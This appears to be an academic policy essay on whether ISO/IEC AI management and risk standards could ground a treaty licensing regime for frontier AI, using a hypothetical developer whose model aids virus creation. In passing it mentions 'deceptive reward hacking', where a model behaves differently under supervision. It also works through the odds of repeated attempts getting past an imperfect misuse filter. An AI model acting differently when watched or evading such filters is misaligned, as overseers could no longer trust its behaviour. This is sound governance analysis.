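The Larkfield case supports the objection that the standards govern process rather than results. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to make and record certain decisions but largely leaves their content to the developer, and whether a release is acceptable depends on that content.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the standard with the EU's AI Act and a voluntary American framework. It similarly concludes that the standard governs the organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or law. Dhiman calls it a category error to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence that a company complies with the Act.

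The standard does set some limits on the developer's freedom. A developer cannot assess only the risks to its own business, and it cannot ignore misuse that it foresees. The standard might also hold developers to customary practice, though this reading seems a stretch. Its definition of "requirement" includes an expectation that is "generally implied", meaning customary for the organisation and its interested parties. If every frontier developer tested for biological dangers before release, an auditor could perhaps fault one that did not. But clause 9.2 directs internal audits at the written requirements of the standard and of the organisation. Custom among developers would also be a weak basis for refusing a licence.

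### What an authority could do with the records

A better reply accepts the argument but points to the records that conformity requires. To conform and still release its model, Larkfield must document that it knew about the virus, how bad it estimated the consequences could be, and that designated managers approved the remaining risk. An authority could demand these documents and question the people responsible, whereas without such a system it might find that nobody at the company had made the decision. It could also compare Larkfield's assessment of this model with that of the previous one, and ask for an explanation if the tests looked worse but the rating had improved.

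Coglianese and Crum add that regulators often know less about AI systems than the firms that build them. They argue that where harms are hidden or hard to specify, management rules may be the only practical option because they can "force AI firms to define more clearly what is ill-defined". This argument is strong for frontier AI, because an authority that did not yet know which dangers to test for could learn about them from developers' assessments, which a rule limited to known dangers would not have produced.

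This reply has three limits. First, the authority needs its own legal power to obtain the records, because under clause 6.1.4 the organisation "can" share its impact assessment with interested parties of its choosing but does not have to. Second, different developers' assessments may be impossible to compare, since each needs to be consistent only with itself. Third, the records may be poor. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may just "go through the motions" when they produce their analyses and plans. They therefore want regulators or other outsiders to audit the firms, and the rules to specify what information the auditors receive.

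### Evidence from workplace safety

Another reply is that management rules work in practice, despite what they leave open. Besides the gains in food safety, Coglianese and Crum cite reductions in toxic air pollution in American states that required firms to plan for prevention. Those programmes were legal requirements overseen by a regulator. A closer parallel to ISO/IEC 42001 is OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety standard that became the basis for ISO 45001. It too requires processes and procedures, and outside bodies certify companies against it.

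In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. To separate this existing difference from the effect of the standard, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed over time. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%.

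The evidence from Spain is less favourable. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) analysed a survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. Certified firms reported about 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, against 62 in the others, and 0.8 serious accidents against 1.3, but neither difference was statistically significant. The only significant difference was in fatal accidents, with 0.59 per 1,000 employees in certified firms against 0.05 in the others. This does not show that certification causes deaths, because Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found certification more common in sectors with worse accident records. They also suggest that some firms seek certificates to gain legitimacy rather than to change how they work.

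The American study deserves more weight on whether the standard itself makes workplaces safer, because it followed matched workplaces over time. It gives good reason to think that process standards can improve results. But the two studies differ on who applies. In the United States it was the safer workplaces, while in Spain it was firms in the more dangerous sectors. A licensing authority therefore could not assume that the developers most eager to conform were the safest.

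The American result also may not fully apply to frontier AI. Workplace injuries are common enough for a factory to count them, find the causes and see whether its changes help. A developer may get no such feedback about biological attacks before the first one happens. A factory can also reduce injuries without anyone deciding how many are acceptable, whereas an authority considering Larkfield's application would have to decide how much risk to accept. A 20% reduction in risk would be worthwhile and might justify requiring every applicant to conform, but the authority would still have to judge whether the remaining 80% was too much.

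### Letting the law supply the criteria

The last reply is that developers must consider outside requirements when they write their criteria. Clause 4.2 requires the organisation to determine its interested parties and their relevant requirements, and a regulator is plainly an interested party. Under clause 5.2, the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and under clause 6.2, the AI objectives must take them into account.

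Suppose a national law implementing a treaty banned the release of any model that gives an untrained person substantial help towards a biological weapon. Larkfield's comparison with rival models would then conflict with a commitment in its policy, and an auditor could object. The law would set the limit, and Larkfield's management system would turn it into scheduled tests, assigned responsibilities and records.

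This would work, but less reliably than it first appears, because Clause 4.2 also lets the organisation decide which of the requirements it will address through the AI management system. Larkfield could leave the treaty rule to its legal department. The rule would still bind the company, but its management system would do little to help it comply. The clause follows template wording that ISO (2023) uses for management system standards in general, with "XXX" in place of the subject, and was not devised with AI in mind.

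An organisation can commit to meeting the law without meeting it. Guidance from ISO (2019) prohibits standards, without exception, from explicitly requiring or recommending compliance with laws, though a standard may require a policy that includes a commitment to comply. The reason given is that voluntary standards are separate from the law, which binds their users anyway. The guidance also describes it as unrealistic to expect an auditor to verify that an organisation is aware of every applicable legal requirement.

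An ISO text on rice shows the difference between requiring a result and requiring a procedure. The 2016 version required that pesticide residues not exceed the legal limits in the country of destination. A 2017 amendment instead required "a procedure to identify the maximum permissible levels". An exporter with such a procedure could meet the new requirement even if its rice exceeded those limits, although it would still be breaking the law.

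However, the same guidance lists as equally acceptable a stronger sentence that would require the exporter to provide evidence that its rice does not exceed the limits. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such sentence about legal limits on AI models, but ISO's rules seem to allow one. A revised standard could require developers to show evidence that a model stays within any legal threshold, without setting the threshold itself. That would make conformity much more useful to a licensing authority.

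Someone would still have to set the threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that there is no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds for when frontier AI risks become severe. If the parties to a treaty agreed on a threshold, the authority could decide the case by applying it directly to Larkfield's test results. If they made conformity to ISO/IEC 42001 the condition for a licence without agreeing on one, the treaty would refer to a standard that refers back to the law, and neither text would contain a limit.

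## ISO/IEC 23894 and the meaning of risk

A treaty drafter who found no limit in ISO/IEC 42001 would probably turn next to ISO/IEC 23894, its companion on risk management. It applies to AI an older standard, ISO 31000, which gives guidelines on managing any type of risk in any organisation. In *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*, Deussen (2022), who works on standards at Microsoft and edited ISO/IEC 23894, describes ISO 31000 as well accepted in industry. The European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged as *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (CEN-CENELEC, 2024).

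ISO/IEC 23894 cannot be used without ISO 31000. It keeps that standard's clause structure and adds material only where AI seems to need it. In the clause on the organisation's framework, eight of the twelve subclauses consist of one sentence stating that the guidance in ISO 31000 applies. ISO/IEC 23894 also takes definitions from a separate risk vocabulary, ISO Guide 73, which Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023) lists as withdrawn. ISO (2018) marks ISO 31000 as due for revision, while ISO/IEC 23894 refers specifically to the 2018 edition. A treaty that named ISO/IEC 23894 would therefore bring in several other documents, some of them out of date.

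### From principles to treatment

ISO 31000 starts from eight principles. Risk management should, for example, fit the organisation's context, involve stakeholders in good time and draw on the best available information. ISO/IEC 23894 adds nothing to three of these principles and gives sensible advice on the other five. Organisations should seek dialogue with diverse internal and external groups, track how people use their systems, and follow new research. They should also consider that historical information about AI can be limited, which is a serious difficulty for a developer estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

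The framework covers leadership, roles, resources and review. The governing body sets the overall risk appetite (how much risk the organisation is willing to take), and management handles individual risks within it. According to BSI's *BS ISO 31000:2018* (2018), the British edition of ISO 31000, the amount and type of risk that the organisation may take should guide its risk criteria. The applicant's own leadership would thus set the limit that a licensing authority is looking for.

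The process then runs through five main steps, which Deussen sets out:

1. The organisation defines the scope, the context and its risk criteria. It decides how to measure consequences and likelihood, how to combine several risks, and how to take account of its own capacity.
2. It identifies risks by listing what is valuable to itself, to individuals and to society, then the sources of risk, the existing controls and the possible consequences.
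3. It analyses how serious and how likely those consequences are.
4. In the risk evaluation, it compares the results with its risk criteria to see where it needs to do more.
5. It chooses a treatment.

The organisation also consults stakeholders, monitors the process and keeps records throughout. Because some AI systems are complex, opaque and unpredictable, ISO/IEC 23894 recommends paying particular attention to individual AI projects and passing the lessons up to the rest of the organisation.

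Deussen lists seven options for treating a risk. The organisation can avoid the risk by not starting or continuing an activity, remove its source, or change its likelihood or consequences. But it can also retain the risk by informed decision, share it through contracts or insurance, or even increase it to pursue an opportunity. Insurance might save Larkfield, the imaginary developer whose model helps untrained users make a virus, from bankruptcy, but it would not prevent any infections.

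Three annexes supply examples. Annex A contains eleven objectives. A blog post by ANSI, the American standards body, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 — Guidance on Risk Management for AI*, lists them alphabetically from accountability to transparency and explainability, with safety between robustness and security. Annex B contains seven sources of risk, including the level of automation, the complexity of the environment and hardware problems. These can help a developer identify risks, but they are categories of cause and do not rank the harms that might follow. Annex C shows how to apply the risk management process throughout an AI system's life cycle. This could help an authority that licensed training and release separately, because a developer could prepare an assessment for each stage instead of one for the whole company.

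### Turning "should" into a duty

Because 23894 is only guidance, a developer could ignore half of it without doing anything the text forbids. It could even describe the omissions as tailoring, since the scope clause allows organisations to customise the guidance to their context.

The simplest fix would be a treaty article requiring developers to read every "should" as "shall". This would work better for some recommendations than for others. Clause 5.2, for example, advises organisations to "consider issuing statements" about their commitment to managing AI risk. If this were mandatory, a board could comply by briefly considering the idea and rejecting it. To secure the statements, a treaty would have to require them and specify their content.

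Clause 6.3.1's recommendation that organisations document an inventory of where they develop and use AI converts much better into a licensing criterion. Negotiators would have to settle whether a research prototype or each fine-tuned version of a model counts as a separate entry, how soon the developer must update the inventory, and whether the authority may compare it with records of computing use. Two inspectors should then reach the same verdict. That verdict would show whether the developer knew what it had built, but Larkfield could still pass by correctly listing its virus-capable model.

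Under clause 5.4.3, top management and oversight bodies should identify individuals "with authority to address AI risks". An inspector could ask for names, but the phrase could cover someone who can only write a warning memo as well as someone who can stop a release. To make this duty useful, a treaty would have to specify that these individuals can halt a training run or release, and who, if anyone, can overrule them.

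Clause 6.1 is the most relevant to the licensing decision, but replacing "should" with "shall" would achieve the least there. The clause recommends "appropriate treatment measures according to the level of risk". If it were mandatory, Larkfield would argue that its leaky filter was appropriate, and the authority would disagree. Negotiators would have to define the levels of risk and specify measures for each, which amounts to writing capability thresholds.

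A treaty could instead leave the standard's verbs unchanged and require developers to justify every departure in writing. This would preserve some flexibility, and the authority could reject a bad justification. It would suit the inventory and the assignment of roles, where good reasons for departing are probably rare. But a developer could release a dangerous model and claim to have followed the recommendation on risk treatment, so it would have no departure to justify.

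### Whose losses count as risk

Even if the standard's wording were binding, the meaning of "risk" would still be a problem. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be positive, negative or both, and a consequence as an outcome "affecting objectives". ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for standards that deal with safety, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A note in CEN-CENELEC's text acknowledges that such differences between standards often cause confusion.

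Larkfield's release shows how much the two definitions can differ. Suppose the company is worth $20 billion and expects the model to earn it $2 billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use the model to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, after which lawsuits would bankrupt Larkfield. Its expected loss is $20 billion divided by 10,000, or $2 million, a thousandth of the expected earnings. The expected number of deaths is 10. If the epidemic would kill ten million people, expected deaths rise to 1,000, but Larkfield's expected loss stays at $2 million because the company can't lose more than it is worth.

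If Larkfield's objectives are financial, the uncertainty around this release is mostly favourable, and the deaths matter only through their cost to the company. Guide 51's definition of risk excludes the $2 billion. Earnings might still affect whether someone judges the risk acceptable, but they could not make the risk itself look smaller.

Objectives under ISO 31000 need not be financial. ISO/IEC 23894 suggests safety as an objective, and its process covers things of value to individuals and society. According to Deussen, the guidance relates to risks to the organisation and treats effects on individuals, society and the environment as part of managing those risks. If Larkfield adopts the prevention of mass deaths as an objective, the epidemic counts in full. The ISO 31000 definition can therefore include harm to outsiders, but how much that harm counts depends on the developer's stated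 objectives, whereas under Guide 51 it counts regardless of them.

The developer has less freedom under ISO/IEC 42001, which requires it to assess consequences for individuals and societies whatever its objectives. Management system standards also define risk simply as the "effect of uncertainty", without mentioning objectives. Under a note in 42001, an organisation is to adopt a view of risk suited to its context and may use the Guide 51 definition. Larkfield could therefore conform while defining risk as a licensing authority would want, but a competitor could conform with a different definition.

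Requiring the Guide 51 definition would be one of the easier changes. Deussen conjectures that approaches to risk management differ in scope and focus but follow comparable processes, and gives the standards for machinery and medical devices as examples. If that is right, a treaty could replace the definition and keep the five steps. The treaty would also need to define harm, because Guide 51 covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment, and a model that helped to rig an election might cause none of these.

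Europe's experience suggests that changing the definition would solve only part of the problem. The European committee drafted a separate standard for the AI Act, which is concerned with danger to people and their rights, and took the standard's definition of risk from Guide 51. The May 2026 draft, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, excludes the management of "risk faced by organizations" from its scope. It defines acceptable risk by the current values of society, so a provider could not simply appeal to its own values. However, it leaves the provider to establish the criteria and does not specify acceptable levels of risk. Larkfield would have to count the ten expected deaths, but it could not determine from the draft whether ten was too many.

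### SC 42's own list of gaps

SC 42 has itself described what the two standards lack for generative AI, which produces new text, images, code and other content. In October 2024 it circulated ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a new Technical Specification, TS 25568. The proposal warns of a problem almost identical to Larkfield's, that generative AI could let malicious users cause harm without specialised training, and gives malware and knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as examples.

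According to the proposal, ISO/IEC 23894 contains no objectives or risk sources related to generative AI. It also lacks detail on which specific consequences to expect and which factors to consider when assessing their likelihood. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no controls for the risks of generative AI, and the existing ISO standards do not identify who is responsible for addressing those risks, which matters when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells the product.

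Proposers have some incentive to find gaps because, according to the form, proposals without adequate justification may fail. The criticism of 42001 is too strong if taken literally, since a general control on testing before deployment applies to a chatbot as much as to a credit-scoring system. ISO/IEC 42001 does lack controls written for generative AI. Still, this analysis came from the committee that wrote both standards, which had no obvious reason to belittle them.

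An outline attached to the proposal, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, sketches how to fill the gaps. It labels two of its eight objectives as new, one of which is that generated knowledge should pose no catastrophic threat to people, society or the environment. Under human autonomy, it includes "deceptive reward hacking", in which a model earns higher rewards by learning to act differently when humans are supervising it. Both are much closer to a frontier licensing authority's concerns than anything in the annexes of 23894.

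However, the outline had no text under its headings for assessing the consequences and likelihood of each risk, or under those for treatment and controls. Blanks are normal in an outline, but these were in the places where the proposal had found the existing standards too thin. The outline did use the verb "shall" for catastrophic threats, but the duty was only to "fully consider" various influences on society and people.

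ISO/IEC (2025) recorded the project as an approved work item in July 2025, and ISO/IEC (2026) recorded the start of consultation or voting on a committee draft on 8 May 2026. The project's title and scope describe it as guidance, so using the finished specification in a treaty would probably raise the same conversion problem as using 23894.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, helps with the question of whose losses count. ISO/IEC described a late draft as guidance for organisations on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable applications can affect individuals and societies, and on using the results in their risk management and management system. Such an assessment would start with the people whom Larkfield's model might infect, whatever the company's objectives. 42001 already requires an impact assessment, and 42005 explains how to carry one out. But 42005 is also guidance, and Larkfield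 still uses its own criteria in the risk management process to decide what to do about the results.

### How much a frontier developer would have to add

In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt 23894 and the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, is mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. It lists several high-priority steps that users should take at a minimum. The table matches most of these steps with the nearest part of 23894.

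| High-priority step | Nearest part of 23894 | What the profile adds |
|---|---|---|
| Make go/no-go decisions | Treatment, which includes not starting or continuing an activity | Decisions at major stages of development and deployment |
| Set risk-tolerance thresholds | Risk criteria | An explicit aim of preventing unacceptable risks |
| Identify foreseeable misuse and catastrophic impacts | Risk identification | Named dangers, including help with weapons and emergent behaviour |
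| Use red teams and adversarial testing | Risk analysis | A way to look for dangerous capabilities |
| Track risks that nobody can yet measure | Monitoring and review | Attention to a risk even without a metric |
| Apply controls throughout the life cycle | Treatment | Gradual scaling, staged release and independent audits |
| Take on the risk work that the developer is best placed to do | Roles and responsibilities | A principle for dividing work along the supply chain |

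Each addition fits somewhere in the existing process, which supports Deussen's view that the steps carry over from one field to another. But the profile adds a lot of material: its guidance section runs to nearly 60 pages, while the whole of 23894 takes about 26. Page counts are a crude measure, and part of the difference comes from following NIST's categories, but a developer that used 23894 without the profile would still have to work out most of what is specific to frontier models.

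A treaty could cite the profile alongside 23894, but the profile lacks some of the advantages of an ISO text. Eight named researchers wrote it, and no national bodies voted on it. The January 2025 version also leaves agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) to future versions.

The profile does contain something close to a ground for refusing a licence. Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's recommendation that where catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the risks can be sufficiently managed. Larkfield's testers have found such a risk, so on a plain reading the company should stop. But this too is only a recommendation, and Larkfield would decide for itself whether a filter that fails once in fifty attempts is sufficient.

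## Capability thresholds and who sets them

A treaty could set a limit on training computation, the model's capabilities, or the risk to the public, rather than leave the decision to developers such as Larkfield. Developers and regulators call all three limits thresholds, but they are suited to different decisions.

### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP. A licensing rule might require permission before anyone starts a training run above that amount. Developers can estimate a run's computation in advance with a common rule of thumb: multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer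 would have to apply. The calculation is quick, but it does not show whether the model could help someone create a dangerous virus.

A capability threshold depends instead on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. An authority could refuse to license the release of any such model until the developer had installed specified safeguards.

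A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself. For example, a treaty could bar any release that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. If Larkfield's 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic applied to a single year, its release would exceed that limit tenfold, regardless of what its rivals sold. A risk threshold is much closer to what the public cares about, but the authority can apply it only if someone can estimate the probability.

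Developers use capability thresholds mainly to decide when to be more careful. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes two decisions. The developer first decides whether the model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, whether safeguards make it safe enough to release. A licensing authority would have to make the second decision, which the companies define more vaguely. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. A precise capability threshold would therefore not be enough to decide a licence application unless the treaty either banned models above it or listed the safeguards they needed.

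The two ISO/IEC standards contain none of these thresholds. Both leave the risk criteria to the developer, and ISO/IEC 42001 treats computing power only as a resource to document.

### What the developers' frameworks add

Developers have written most of the existing capability thresholds themselves, in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link the thresholds to evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, says that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that laws in California, New York and the EU have built on them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve such policies.

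*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), written by a team convened at Oxford, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, namely ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and the medical device standard ISO 14971. The team chose these companies' frameworks as among the most established. It did not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail because that standard governs much more than risk.

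The frameworks are more specific than the general risk standards about which catastrophic risks to assess, which early signs of danger trigger fuller testing, and which safeguards to use, such as misuse filters and staged release. Meta's framework ties its risk levels to decisions to stop development, withhold the model or release it. Some frameworks also provide for incident reports and external testing, which the general standards rarely cover.

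The standards are better at requiring organisations to give reasons for their decisions. They define risk, require organisations to look for dangers nobody has listed yet, and connect the results of an analysis to likelihood and consequences. They require managers to provide enough staff and money, a requirement most frameworks leave vague or omit. They also require a plan for each safeguard and a check on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

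For licensing, the most important finding by Ziosi and colleagues is that the thresholds are "only implicitly connected to risk". A framework may describe a dangerous capability and the safeguards it requires without explaining how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, or how the company reached those estimates. It is also unclear whether the fourth level for biological weapons and the fourth level for automated AI research represent equal risks. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed published documents, and they acknowledge several times that companies may do more internally. An authority could ask to see that work, which it would need in order to understand why each company set its thresholds where it did.

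### The frameworks in 2026

At least three of the five companies changed their frameworks in 2026 or began to. Meta's version 1.1 dates from July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The 2026 changes tie the thresholds slightly more closely to risk, but they also make the companies' decisions depend more on what their competitors do.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. One of its thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Larkfield's model would probably reach it. For each threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. For this one, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely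 to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. Its previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. On balance, GovAI prefers this candour to promises that a company would not keep. The new policy also requires regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) says quantify risk across all its deployed models. These reports partly supply what the Oxford comparison found missing.

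Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, is closer to the language of the standards. A model reaches its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines probability with severity, but the definition of the level gives no figure for either. The company's own governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If so, the added risk is probably low according to the framework, which is the argument Larkfield used to justify its release.

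The Frontier Model Forum warns that comparing a new model's risk with that of models already released can lead to "risk creep". If each new model is allowed to raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by a tenth over the level rival models have already produced, ten releases could raise it to 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times its starting level without any developer breaking its own rule. Developers could instead use a fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023, but a company that does so alone may put itself at a disadvantage to its competitors.

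A treaty could remove much of that difficulty. If every developer in the countries that joined had to meet the same fixed limit, careful companies would lose nothing to careless ones in those countries. The companies' retreat from unilateral promises is therefore better evidence that governments should set common thresholds than that thresholds don't work.

A written capability threshold led OpenAI to pause some work in August, with no licensing authority involved. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold and that its release required stronger safeguards.

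But OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests and interpreted the results. By mid-August it was also rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Revisions can be sensible. Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times since 2025, once to better fit the danger it was worried about. It also reported in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Still, a licensing authority could hardly let an applicant revise a licence condition while its application was pending.

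### One failure in a billion flight hours

Frontier AI has no numerical limit comparable to aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying nonstop would take about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours.

Engineers can't verify such a low failure rate by waiting for failures, so they break the system into parts whose failure rates they can measure. Suppose an aircraft has three independent hydraulic channels and needs only one to land. If each fails about once in a thousand hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is (1/1,000)^3, or one in a billion.

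Service records then provide a check on the estimate. If 10,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 30 million hours a year and takes 33 years to reach a billion, but the estimate could prove wrong much sooner. A rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours predicts an average of 0.15 failures in the first five years, with about a 1% chance of two or more. Two would be strong evidence that the engineers had made a mistake, perhaps by treating the channels as independent when a single leak could drain all three.

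This works because everyone agrees on what a flight hour and a catastrophic failure are, the parts have known failure rates, and investigators hear about almost every crash. According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI developers have much less evidence to work from. Nuclear engineers can often use components' past failure rates, whereas estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numbers that do exist often come from expert opinion. The same model can also be used for almost any purpose, and the main worry is often deliberate misuse.

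Larkfield has one number, its filter's failure rate of one in fifty. But it would learn little about one patient attacker from a billion conversations with harmless users. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them gets past the filter at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. If Larkfield added a second filter with the same failure rate, and the two were independent, a single attempt would get past both only once in 2,500 times. But an attacker will look for wording that defeats both at once, a problem that hydraulic channels don't face. Even if Larkfield knew its filters' exact failure rates, it would not know how many people want to make a virus or how many of them could finish the laboratory work.

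Aviation engineers have no credible way to measure a one-in-a-billion probability of error in flight software, so they do not normally assign one. Instead, they follow DO-178C, a standard that requires more demanding development and testing the worse the consequences of an error would be. Regulators accept a process where a number is unobtainable, which is good evidence for defenders of process standards. But the regulator, not the aircraft maker, defines in its rules what counts as a catastrophic failure, and that classification determines how strict the process must be. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable external severity scale to determine how much a developer must do.

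### Proposals for common risk tiers

Researchers have tried to design such a scale for AI. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. A risk tier is a category based on expected harm, with responses fixed in advance. There might be four tiers, ranging from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". A developer should not deploy a system if safeguards cannot reduce its risk to an acceptable level.

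Caputo and colleagues would base risk tiers on the probability of harm wherever the evidence allows. In one of their illustrations, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. Where the margin of error is too wide, they would describe a set of harmful scenarios and use partial versions of each to define the lower tiers. They would base tiers on capabilities alone only as a last resort, whereas companies now rely mainly on capability tests because they are simpler to carry out.

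Caputo and colleagues consider cyberattacks the best candidate for numerical thresholds. Security specialists already have a baseline of attacks, organisations report many incidents, and AI models will probably break into weak systems before strong ones. Small harms would then give warning of large ones. Biological attacks offer few such warnings, and Caputo and colleagues consider the severity of losing control of an AI system very hard to estimate. A treaty that used common tiers would probably need numerical thresholds for some dangers and descriptive ones for others.

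Common numerical tiers would help with risk creep, because an authority could add up the risks from different developers. If the parties accepted a total chance of 1 in 10,000 a year and expected to license 20 models, they could allow each model 1 in 200,000. Adding the chances is accurate enough when they are this small. Rules that compare each model with its rivals don't set a total risk that could be divided this way.

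*Risk Tiers* says the boundaries between tiers should depend on society's tolerance for risk, which governments might learn through surveys or by studying the risks people already accept. It does not propose where those boundaries should lie. Caputo and colleagues call the question of who sets the levels political, and observe that without regulation, companies are setting them.

### Acceptable risk as a political choice

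Many people would object to SC 42, rather than a legislature, deciding how much risk is acceptable. Two engineers with the same evidence can disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster is worth a faster cure for cancer, without either making a technical mistake. Voters can at least remove legislators over their answer, but the people an epidemic would kill have no vote in SC 42. A country's vote there may belong to a private association, as America's does, and companies with a stake in the result can supply the experts. Deussen, who edited ISO/IEC 23894, works for Microsoft, which has its own frontier safety framework.

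The companies largely agree with the objection. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that the final decision on acceptable risks and benefits needs public debate and suitable governance. Anthropic thinks its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors might review these arguments in the meantime, through voluntary arrangements.

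One option is to divide the work. Governments would decide that no model may give an untrained person substantial help towards a biological weapon, and a standards committee would specify what "substantial" means in a test. This division is useful, but defining "substantial" also requires a judgement about acceptable risk. Suppose untrained volunteers complete 5% of a set of laboratory tasks on their own and 15% with a model's help. A committee can say how large the trial must be to measure that ten-point difference reliably. Whether ten points is too much depends on how many false alarms and missed dangers people are willing to tolerate. The committee could propose a figure, but governments would have to understand that trade-off and approve the figure.

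### How medical devices manage without a number

Medical device regulators have relied for years on ISO 14971, which requires manufacturers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify an acceptable level of risk. As written, ISO/IEC 42001 has the same gap.

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to write down their criteria for acceptable risk, but other rules limit the criteria a maker of heart monitors can choose. EU law requires it to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and an independent body must examine the manufacturer's evidence before sale for all but the lowest-risk devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a high-risk device. Other standards set numerical limits for particular kinds of equipment. IEC 60601-1 allows no more than 10 microamperes to leak into a patient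 in normal use through a part applied directly to the heart. A manufacturer whose criteria allowed 500 microamperes could satisfy ISO 14971's requirement for written criteria, but it would have great difficulty selling the monitor.

ISO 14971 is also stricter than the developers' frameworks about comparisons with similar products. Ziosi and colleagues note that a manufacturer can reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences might affect hazardous situations. They could not tell whether frontier developers do the same when they rely on comparisons with other models. Larkfield said only that two rivals offered "similar help".

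The medical case weakens the political objection in one respect. A committee of engineers chose the limit of 10 microamperes, which is in effect a decision about acceptable risk, and few people complain that parliament should have made it. But the engineers had evidence about how much current disturbs a heart, and regulators were free to reject their figure. The patient who bears the risk of a monitor also benefits from it, whereas the benefits of Larkfield's model go to its customers and shareholders, and the epidemic could kill people who have never used it, in countries that never approved it. A standards committee has a much weaker claim to decide on its own what risk from the model is acceptable.

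So a standard that leaves acceptability to the manufacturer can be useful in a licensing system if the law and product-specific limits constrain the manufacturer's choice. For frontier AI, ISO/IEC 42001 could serve the same function as ISO 14971, but nobody has yet written a product-specific limit equivalent to the leakage limit.

### The EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. The chapter takes a middle course by specifying what a developer's thresholds must look like but leaving most of their values open.

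| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four that every developer must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Which other risks its model poses |
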